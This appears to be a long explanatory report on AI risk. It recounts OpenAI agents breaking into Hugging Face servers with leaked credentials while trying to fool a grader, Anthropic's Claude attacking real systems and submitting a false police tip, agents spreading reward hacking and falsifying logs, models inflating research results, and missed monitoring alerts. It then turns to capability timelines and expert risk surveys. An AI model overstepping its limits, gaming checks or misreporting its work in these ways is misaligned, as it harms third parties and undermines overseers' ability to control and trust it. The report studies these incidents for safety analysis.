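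Many of the exercises probably have no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and 93 percent of the exercises that agents later discussed were among those 198. On July 8, agents that were stuck found a way to leave each other messages in a service that OpenAI provided for installing software. More than 50 agents were posting within hours. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and one had assigned hundreds of tasks to others.

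The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden text without doing the exercise. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that a grader would check how they had obtained the text and disqualify them. So they looked for ways to fool the grader, and some hoped to learn how it worked from material on Hugging Face. On July 10 an agent found login credentials for Hugging Face accounts on the public internet. The next day agents got into the company's servers. Hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join in, and about 700 eventually took part.

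OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check the agents anticipated. It checked only the answer, so the agents could have passed by submitting the text they already had.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) adds that the agents reached five customer datasets, which appeared to relate to AI tests, and that Hugging Face found no unauthorized change in the software it shipped. The agents also took over a virtual computer that another company's customer had rented. After the attack on Hugging Face ended, they gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Nobody was hurt, and Amodei called the economic damage minimal.

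### What drove the agents

METR's investigators classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Ninety-seven were trying to get information about the grader or access to it, and 89 were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. Twenty-one were also trying to help the other agents. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that could help only the others. METR did not list harming Hugging Face or anyone else as a motive.

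The agents knew they were breaking the rules. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and one overrode its doubts with the words "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. One agent asked the others whether it could email the owner of a dataset, and another vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, although both were probably helping to hack the company at the time. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

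OpenAI traced some of this behavior to training. Elaborate cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and the training then rewarded it. Rewards for persistence and for working with other agents probably contributed too. If so, the behavior came partly from traits that developers deliberately encourage, so it is more likely to recur than a one-off fault.

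OpenAI set the scope and dates of METR's investigation, which did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators had six days and more material than they could read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, read most of it. METR noticed that the model tended to adopt the agents' point of view, and could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators. The counts of messages and agents are more reliable than the account of the agents' motives.

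### Similar behavior in Anthropic's models

Like OpenAI's models, Anthropic's Claude has broken into real systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases. In each, Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Claude then attacked real organizations' systems as if they were part of the exercise. A search of about 481 million records of Claude's work found no other case as serious.

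A model that attacks a real company because its developer said the company was fictional has misunderstood its situation, which is less worrying than deciding to ignore limits. However, when Anthropic edited one of the records to make it clearer that the setting was real, Mythos 5 still attacked, though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. Anthropic stressed that each case involved a single copy of Claude, which never tried to hide its actions or work with other agents.

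Britain's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with real internet access and without the usual safeguards. In 9 of 43 attempts, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

On October 9 the company disclosed a set of milder cases, this time from both its tests and its internal use of Claude. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds. Claude had:

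- exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitted sensitive forms on real websites;
- worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or a special key;
- used link-shortening services to evade limits on the tool it used to read web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies, and Anthropic briefed the White House. The company judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

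In the oddest case, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18, on a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, it submitted a made-up tip for the police about someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that Claude's instructions forbade logging in or entering personal data but did not mention forms. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned of it from Anthropic more than eleven weeks later.

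Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that most of these cases were forms of what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot finish a task. OpenAI's agents did much the same on a much larger scale. Because the two companies train their models separately, the fact that both found this fault is good evidence that many present-day models have a motive to break rules, though a narrow one that depends on the task.

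### How cheating spreads between agents

The agent that wrote "peers doing it" raises the question of whether agents misbehave more around other agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests for its code was faulty, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

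Only 7 percent of agents cheated when Vaid had them work alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' submissions and whether the system had accepted them. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated.

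Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and placed one persistent cheater in each. Every agent could see six neighbors' work. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share that cheated rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three rounds. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

The agents did not always keep cheating. When the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Warnings also reduced cheating in some settings. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 cheated after one warning from an honest teammate, and 2 cheated after a second. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. That suggests developers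 can train this behavior away, although Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model did.

Cheating on a faulty test is much less serious than attacking a company, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The finding matters mainly for how people test models. A developer that tests one agent at a time may find that it almost always follows the rules, and then sell it to customers who run hundreds together.

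### How much damage such agents could do

The July attack went further than the AI Security Institute's simulations because it hit systems in use at a real company, Hugging Face. The agents found previously unknown flaws, combined them and spread through several groups of servers within about a day. They also did things together that a single agent could not have done, such as sacrificing one agent's run to learn something that helped the others.

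But the swarm was also clumsy. Agents got in each other's way, ignored requests to pause and confidently believed theories about their surroundings that turned out to be wrong. After days of work, they had found no general way to fool the grader. It was not checking what they thought it was, and they failed to work out that they had already won. Agents that make these mistakes are not yet good at long plans.

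Forty-one servers are also far from $100 billion in losses, and nothing else that METR or OpenAI reported comes close to that scale. The research model might have done much more if it had been trying to cause damage, but nobody has published a test of that.

### Whether people could stop them

People did stop the agents, but slowly, and they missed several chances to do it sooner:

- In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an earlier message board and noticed that some agents had reached the internet.
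- On June 27 a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On July 4 the agents' activity knocked out the software service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the message board, and restarted the tests on July 7.
- Early on July 12, in the middle of the attack, many of the agents stopped running at the same moment. METR thinks something outside the agents ended their runs, but does not know what.
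- On July 13 Hugging Face locked out those that remained.
- On July 19 another alert finally led OpenAI to investigate. It connected its agents to the attack the next day.

The agents lasted this long mostly because people misread the warnings. They put little effort into hiding from humans, and METR found only rare and weak signs that they reasoned about how to avoid being noticed. At least a fifth of them showed interest in falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent managed it in small trials, but they were trying to deceive the automated grader. The same techniques would work on people, though. One of the investigators wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the incident was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get". It could be the last if later agents learn to conceal what they do.

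OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is probably somewhat optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring with that incident in mind, and the next incident may look different. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and nobody did on June 27. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Anthropic has gone a step further with a system, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that blocks attempted escapes before they happen, ends the task and alerts a person.

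The developer's greatest advantage is that the agents run on its computers. OpenAI could end the incident by stopping the tests, and it later deactivated and encrypted the research model. An AI system would be much harder to stop if it could copy itself to computers outside the company and keep running there. OpenAI reported no such attempt in its summary of the incident. But the agents gained administrator control of a research cluster, and an agent trying to copy a model would probably start by getting that kind of access.

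Of the three requirements, there is least evidence that present-day models can withstand a determined effort to shut them down. They have not shown this ability, though they have shown that they will break rules to finish a task and that they can do real damage.

### The official verdicts

The International AI Safety Report found that current systems lack the abilities needed for a loss of control. That finding still holds under the report's strict definition, since OpenAI regained control within days of starting to look. But it predates the summer's incidents, and it is wrong to cite it now as proof that AI agents cannot get out of a test environment. The UN's scientific panel, which used a broader definition and later evidence, was more worried in September. OpenAI wrote that the abilities of today's models "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents".

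Anthropic has become less confident that its models are safe. When it assessed Mythos Preview in the spring, it called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". It did not believe the model had dangerous goals of its own, though it had seen the model break rules to finish difficult tasks. In its risk report of August 14, the company rated the chance of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that this rating does not cover automated AI research or chemical and biological weapons, which the report treats as separate threats.

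The August assessment covers the period up to July 15, three days before Claude sent the false tip to the police. The Anthropic incidents described above, OpenAI's role in the Hugging Face attack and Vaid's results all became public after July 15. Most of this newer evidence concerns motive, and it weakens the argument that the risk is "low" because models usually follow instructions. "Low" is still a reasonable rating for the models of mid-2026, mainly because people can switch them off. Aside from any doubts about a company grading itself, the rating applies only to Anthropic's models, and the worst incident so far involved OpenAI's.

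### Amodei's forecast

Amodei worries that by about March to September 2027, a swarm as misaligned as the July swarm but more capable could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet. A botnet is a network of hacked computers that run commands from whoever controls it. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. He does not claim that the July swarm itself could have caused a catastrophe.

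For this to happen, all of the following would have to be true:

1. AI agents become far better at hacking within a year.
2. They remain as willing to ignore limits as the July agents were.
3. They have some reason to seize computers on that scale.
4. The safeguards around them fail, or people notice too late.
5. Defenders cannot quickly clean the hacked computers.

The growth in hacking ability is easier to believe than the others, given how fast Mythos improved in the AI Security Institute's tests.

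One objection is that the incidents happened in unusual conditions. OpenAI's agents faced impossible tasks with their safeguards off, and the company later found that a model's tendency to attack computer systems in these exercises could fall more than a hundredfold under ChatGPT's normal setup. That reduction is valuable but might not be enough. If 1 run in 100 went wrong in the test, a hundredfold drop would leave 1 in 10,000, and ten million runs would still produce 1,000 cases. Most of those would involve lone agents, though, and the July attack depended on hundreds of agents that could communicate with each other. A stronger reply is that companies first run their newest models in their own laboratories, often with fewer safeguards than customers get. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with access to tools, which should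 make a repeat less likely there.

Defenders will also have better AI, but a botnet can avoid well-defended targets such as banks and grow on home routers, old office computers and other devices that nobody updates. Few of those devices could run a frontier model, which needs specialized chips, so the developer could still shut down the swarm itself. But simple malicious programs that the swarm left behind could keep spreading without it, as ordinary computer worms do.

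The best objection is that the agents were trying to pass a test, and controlling the entire internet would have been a strange way to do that. METR found that their interest in Hugging Face fell sharply, partly because the attack was turning up nothing useful about the grader. But 66 of the 100 agents that METR classified also showed a broader interest in shared computers or credentials, and OpenAI saw some stop thinking about their own tasks and start gathering access for the group. Computers and credentials are useful for almost any goal, so a swarm that was stuck for long enough might keep collecting them. Amodei's forecast depends heavily on the guess that it would do so without limit.

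Models' willingness to break rules may also change. Pachocki says that OpenAI's newer Astra model is much better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Opus 5.5 resisted every attempt to tempt it in Vaid's experiments. If such improvements hold up among large groups of agents working for days, a more capable swarm might be less dangerous than the one in July. The forecast is therefore a reasonable warning about what could happen if companies did nothing, but a weak basis for expecting a takeover by any particular date.

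Several observations would help to settle the matter:

| What to watch | Would support the forecast | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior on impossible tasks | New models still attack outside systems, even with normal safeguards on | New models stop or report the problem, even among agents that cheat |
| Aims | Agents gather computers and credentials that their tasks do not require | Agents stop once they have what the task needs |
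| Reach | One swarm breaks into many unrelated organizations | Swarms get into a few targets and stall |
| Persistence | Agents regain access after defenders lock them out, or copy themselves elsewhere | A lockout or shutdown ends the incident, as it did in July |
| Concealment | Investigators find that agents hid their actions from people | Monitoring catches new kinds of misbehavior early |

If no botnet has appeared by September 2027, that alone will not show Amodei was wrong, because his warning may have led companies to prevent one. Controlled tests would be more informative. Since the incident, OpenAI has built one that measures how readily a model attacks the systems around it during ExploitGym exercises. OpenAI could run the same test on every new model, using large groups of agents that can communicate, and publish the results.

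## How soon far more dangerous systems could follow

Amodei's forecast is about a swarm of agents that nobody has built yet. Many others who want drastic action are also more worried about future models than present ones. Much of the dispute is therefore about how soon those models will arrive.

Suppose a law takes two years to write, pass and bring into force. If models that could cause a catastrophe are five years away, lawmakers can watch the evidence for three years before they start. If such models are 18 months away, lawmakers are already six months late, even if every model on sale today is safe.

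### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of how fast AI is progressing is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. METR measures length by how long the task would take a skilled person, so a model with a five-hour horizon may finish a five-hour task in minutes.

METR gives each model a large set of tasks, mostly in software. In a March note, METR (2026) explained that the set then had about 230 tasks, which would take people anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. A model usually tries each one eight times. METR then fits a curve to the passes and failures:

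*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the time horizon and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. The same curve gives the horizon for 80 percent success, which is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model in March, had a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours but an 80 percent horizon of only a little over one hour.

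From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

At one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would double about 3.3 times in a year. That would multiply it by about 10, to 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work for a person. At the old pace of one doubling every seven months, it would grow only to about 90 hours.

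For the 270 hours to indicate danger, several other things would have to be true:

- **The pace holds.** The online post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, makes up a sizable share of spending on computing power. The November figures show no such slowdown.
- **The long tasks are as long as METR thinks.** In January, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest.
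- **Skill at checkable tasks carries over to work that is harder to judge.**
- **Half the time is often enough.** A hacker who can cheaply try 100 times may need far less than 50 percent. A company that wants to leave a research program unattended needs much more.
- **The new abilities help attackers, or uncontrolled agents, more than they help defenders.**

A model that can complete tasks ten times as long also isn't necessarily ten times as capable. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no equivalent of the Celsius scale, on which each degree adds the same amount of heat.

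Forecasts based on the trend have done fairly well so far. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March she thought this was much too low, explaining in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Opus 4.6 was already at 12 hours. The plausible range for that model was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her January guess, but it comes from a different set of tasks.

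### How much AI speeds up AI research

The pace could also increase if AI does more of the work of improving AI. METR looked for this during 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on test scores, staffing and computing power. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

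Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many test results have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models.

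METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reported that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the explanation and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Some acceleration is likely on this evidence, but its size is very uncertain. A speedup of 1.1 times would hardly matter for policy, while at 2.9 times, one year would bring almost three years of progress at the old rate.

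OpenAI has published two reports on its own work, both called *Research acceleration*. In September, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In November, OpenAI (2026) estimated that its agents completed 46 percent of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, noted that success varied greatly with the kind of work. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of the tasks that involved code for running finished models.

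When researchers produce more code, AI progress does not necessarily speed up by the same factor. In July, METR (2026) considered a case in which Anthropic's researchers were producing eight times as much code as before. If coding had taken half their time, a standard economic formula would put their total output at 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times the old level. This assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Progress would probably speed up by a smaller factor, since it also depends on computing power for experiments.

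Researchers' own impressions are an even weaker guide. METR (2026) noted in May that people in an early 2025 study overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by an average of 40 percentage points. That month METR (2026) also reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report, and found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk.

### Tests of original research

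Outside tests suggest that AI is much worse at research when nobody supplies the ideas. The research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In that method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips and no internet access. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

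Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score, and their reasoning showed that they knew this was misleading. Newer models did better, but they had probably seen the paper in training and still didn't match it. Even so, Owen and Bye thought progress had been "exceptionally fast" and that scores were far better than they would have been a year earlier.

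In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results like conference submissions. They rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

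The agents did all the engineering without help, but their research judgment was poor. They tested ideas on tiny or artificial datasets and dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers pointed out flaws, the agents mostly added caveats and carried on. They left more than half of the $3,000 unspent. Repeating one of the questions with a different model produced much the same outcome.

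Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the submissions. The researchers included Kapoor and Narayanan, who had publicly argued that AI is a normal technology. But the result fits other evidence. METR recently asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), an agent chose its own questions and wrote five papers, but even AI reviewers gave them low ratings for novelty.

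These failures are compatible with METR's finding at Anthropic, because agents that can do the engineering speed up human researchers even if they can't replace them. Suppose that choosing ideas and judging results takes 40 percent of a research team's time, and AI cannot help with it. Even if AI did the other 60 percent instantly, the team would work only 2.5 times as fast. AI could raise that limit only by getting better at choosing ideas and judging results, which it now does badly.

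### Narayanan's chain of distinctions

In September, Anthropic published a chart of how much of its research work AI was doing, and some people took it as a sign that superintelligence was near. Narayanan replied in a note on Substack, where he posts as aisnakeoil, that they were confusing six different things:

1. **Task delegation:** people hand tasks to AI.
2. **Task automation:** AI does those tasks without help.
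3. **Process automation:** AI runs the research as a whole, including the work between tasks.
4. **Faster progress:** better models arrive sooner.
5. **Recursive self-improvement:** AI builds its successors, which then do the same.
6. **Intelligence explosion:** this loop very quickly produces superintelligence.

OpenAI's figures support his distinction between delegating tasks and automating them. Its agents failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave them. Someone also has to check work that looks successful, as the misleading reports in Epoch AI's test showed. But the success rate doubled between March and October, so the gap between delegating and automating may not last long.

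Narayanan expects people to remain necessary even when AI can do every task that anyone can specify. People would do the essential work between those tasks, which is hard to put into instructions. The agents' poor judgment in the study by Kirgis and colleagues supports his view for now, but he doesn't rely on this result because he thinks developers might soon overcome such weaknesses.

His argument about faster progress is weaker. His main evidence is that AI now writes nearly all the code at many software companies, but they release products only moderately faster, and the benefit to users is unclear. He also points out that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. If everyone consults similar models, their ideas may become more alike. These are good reasons to doubt that more output means more progress, but METR's later report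 suggests that progress at Anthropic did speed up, apparently while people were still running the research. Progress can therefore speed up before process automation.

Narayanan could reply that METR measured the wrong thing. He thinks people recognize real scientific progress only in retrospect, and Anthropic's index mostly covers tasks with clear answers. That would be a serious objection to a claim about wiser or more creative models, but it matters less for hacking, where an attack usually either works or fails.

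Better tools can speed up AI research without AI systems improving themselves on their own. At OpenAI, people still set priorities and choose which results to pursue. Narayanan thinks this human bottleneck is good for safety, and that fully automated self-improvement would be a better target for regulation than computing power.

### Would self-improvement lead to an explosion?

Even a closed loop, in which AI does all the research, might not speed up, because each new advance may be harder to find than the last. Suppose the first generation takes 12 months to build its successor, each new generation works 1.5 times as fast as the one before, and each advance takes twice as much work as the previous one. The second generation would then need 12 × 2 ÷ 1.5, or 16 months, to build its successor, and the third would need about 21.

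If each advance instead takes only 1.2 times as much work, the waits shrink to 9.6 months, then 7.7, and so on. They add up to no more than 60 months, no matter how many generations follow. This second case is an intelligence explosion, at least until the loop runs short of something it cannot speed up, such as chips or electricity.

*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarized the debate over which case is more realistic. The writer Ramez Naam argued in September that AI could automate only short pieces of research and that further progress would need exponentially more money and computing power. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that progress had accelerated, but that each new gain cost more than the last. They concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

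Dwarkesh Patel expects one anyway. He compares AI research to mathematics, where models went from failing at four-digit addition in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. In both fields, developers can check answers automatically and give models thousands of rounds of practice. Epoch AI has found some evidence that checking matters. Three of its four measures of AI ability showed an acceleration, and those three mainly cover programming and mathematics. But Epoch AI's own invention test counts against Patel's comparison, because it had a clear score and the models still did badly. By October they had not improved at it as suddenly as they did at mathematics, though they still may.

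Naam also argued in September that there was no sign of acceleration, but METR's report has since undercut that claim. More recently, he has argued that time horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's tests with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the test-based horizons were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those from Google's for the same models. His figures imply that OpenAI's agents reached that success rate only on tasks of up to about 12 minutes.

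This is a good reason not to treat 27 hours as the length of job a company can hand over. It is less convincing as evidence of slow improvement, because OpenAI's researchers give their agents harder work as the agents get better, which holds down the success rate. Some real requests may also be unclear or impossible, while test tasks usually have a solution.

The AI Futures Project drew the opposite conclusion from the new evidence. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that, if METR is right, AI alone is now speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was below 4 percent even in the most aggressive version of their forecasting model. All of them now expect that in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, a company will be better off with only AI researchers than with only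 the world's best human researchers. They put the chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent.

They used several methods, which gave central dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. But METR's report influenced them more than any other source, so the methods agree partly because several start from the same uncertain number. If the true speed-up due to AI were 1.2, they would lose much of their reason for changing their minds.

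Noah Smith, an economics writer, increasingly doubts that an intelligence explosion is the right thing to argue about. His doubt makes sense for several of the dangers in this dispute. To take down a power grid, a model would need to be much better at hacking than today's models, but it would not need to be a superintelligence. If horizons keep doubling at their present rate, models may reach that level within a year or two, even if Garicano and Imas are right about everything.

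An intelligence explosion matters much more to someone who fears extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on superintelligence. Researchers would have years to study earlier systems if progress toward it were slow, but might have only months if it were sudden.

### Measurements that would help, and who has them

Researchers could repeat the test by Kirgis and colleagues with the newest models, dozens of unpublished papers and graders who do not know which submissions come from AI. The team already plans a larger round. If agents began to produce papers that experts accepted, the human bottleneck Narayanan describes would be easing. Epoch AI could also test many inventions instead of one, using only those too recent for the models to have seen.

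Measuring how much AI speeds up a whole company is harder. One approach is to choose at random which tasks researchers may use AI for. METR (2026) found that developers now leave the tasks on which they most want AI's help out of these experiments, so the results probably underestimate its effect. Ho (2026), in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, proposed tracking automation with a detailed list of research tasks, named after the US government's database of what each occupation involves. The list would show which tasks people still do and whether they are becoming fewer.

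The companies have most of the other evidence. They know how good their unreleased models are, how much computing power each improvement takes and how much of the work AI does. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out that someone who looks only at public models could reasonably see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration is much harder to dismiss when the unreleased models are included.

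Anthropic let METR see such data but removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This concern is reasonable, because publishing a better way to train models could lead to dangerous ones sooner. The cuts also suit Anthropic commercially, and outsiders can't tell how much of the missing material would have helped a rival.

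Anthropic's public statements have been less alarming than its private ones. Its published risk report for August put the speed-up from AI at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a confidential version, which METR read, Anthropic wrote that the speed-up could plausibly be more than double. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic said in November that it had met that threshold.

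Naam wants Anthropic to publish figures like OpenAI's, which would let outsiders check the trend without learning how to train a better model. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena the rest of the evidence. Lawmakers could then examine it while keeping it secret from Anthropic's competitors.

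## How much risk and how much evidence justify drastic action

Even if lawmakers could read everything AI companies keep secret, they would still have to decide how likely a catastrophe must be to justify a recall or a pause. They would also have to decide how much to trust any estimate of that likelihood, since no AI catastrophe has happened yet and every estimate rests partly on judgment.

### The Delphi study of 272 experts

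*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* contains the broadest recent set of estimates. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland ran the study from September to November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to 2030. They did this twice, first assuming no new measures against AI risks, and then assuming that governments and organizations would take pragmatic, cost-effective ones. Assuming no new measures, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks an average chance of catastrophe of at least 10 percent. The table shows five of them.

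| Risk | No new measures | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or hacking | 21.5% | 12% |
| Use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Races between developers or countries | 16.6% | 7% |

These are estimates of the chance of a catastrophe in any of ten kinds of harm the researchers listed, not just the chance that a million people die. The University of Queensland (2026) summarized the threshold as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, "or global collapse of democracy and civil rights".

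The results also depend on who took part. To qualify, people needed two years of work on AI risk or three substantial publications on it, and 269 of the 272 had the work experience. People who choose to work on a danger probably think it is more serious than their colleagues do, as the researchers acknowledged. Some participants nominated themselves. Of the 826 experts whose invitations the researchers could track, only 163 took part. About 79 percent of the sample came from Europe or North America, and just nine people worked at frontier AI companies. Participants rated only the risks they claimed to know well, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

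The averages may also exaggerate the typical view. If nine experts say 1 percent and a tenth says 60, the average is 6.9 percent, although nearly all of them said 1. Even with pragmatic measures, all 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content, kept at least a 5 percent chance of catastrophe. That is hard to believe, and it suggests that people sharing out 100 points are reluctant to give the worst outcome almost no points.

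The figures also can't be added up to give an overall chance of catastrophe, which the researchers did not estimate. Eighteen independent risks, each with a 10 percent chance, would give an 85 percent chance of at least one catastrophe, but these risks may not be independent because a single disaster could fall under several headings.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* notes that a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years would be "intolerable" under most established risk-management frameworks, such as guidelines for dams. Engineers can estimate the risk of a dam failing from records of past failures, whereas the AI figures are opinions about unprecedented events. If those figures are roughly right, the comparison is a good argument for taking the danger seriously, but it isn't evidence that they are right.

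### What the forecasting panels found

The Forecasting Research Institute asks experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) more precise questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's panel of 339 experts, who make monthly forecasts.

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of humanity, or some 800 million people, die within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance at 0.08 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2100 if AI progressed slowly. If it progressed rapidly, matching or surpassing the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030, the median expert put the chance at 1 percent by 2030 and 10 percent by 2100.

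The panel also considered a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62 percent chance by 2050 and, if it happened, a one-in-four chance that it would happen by 2031. Together these imply a chance of roughly 16 percent by 2031. In the Delphi study, dangerous capabilities alone had a 21.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even though the threshold was a million deaths instead of 50. Some of the gap exists because the Delphi study also counted political harms, but much of it probably comes from differences in who answered and how the researchers asked the questions.

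Bringing together people who disagree doesn't guarantee that they will settle on one estimate. When the Forecasting Research Institute assembled 22 people who disagreed about AI, the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, more than 160 times the skeptical group's estimate of 0.12 percent.

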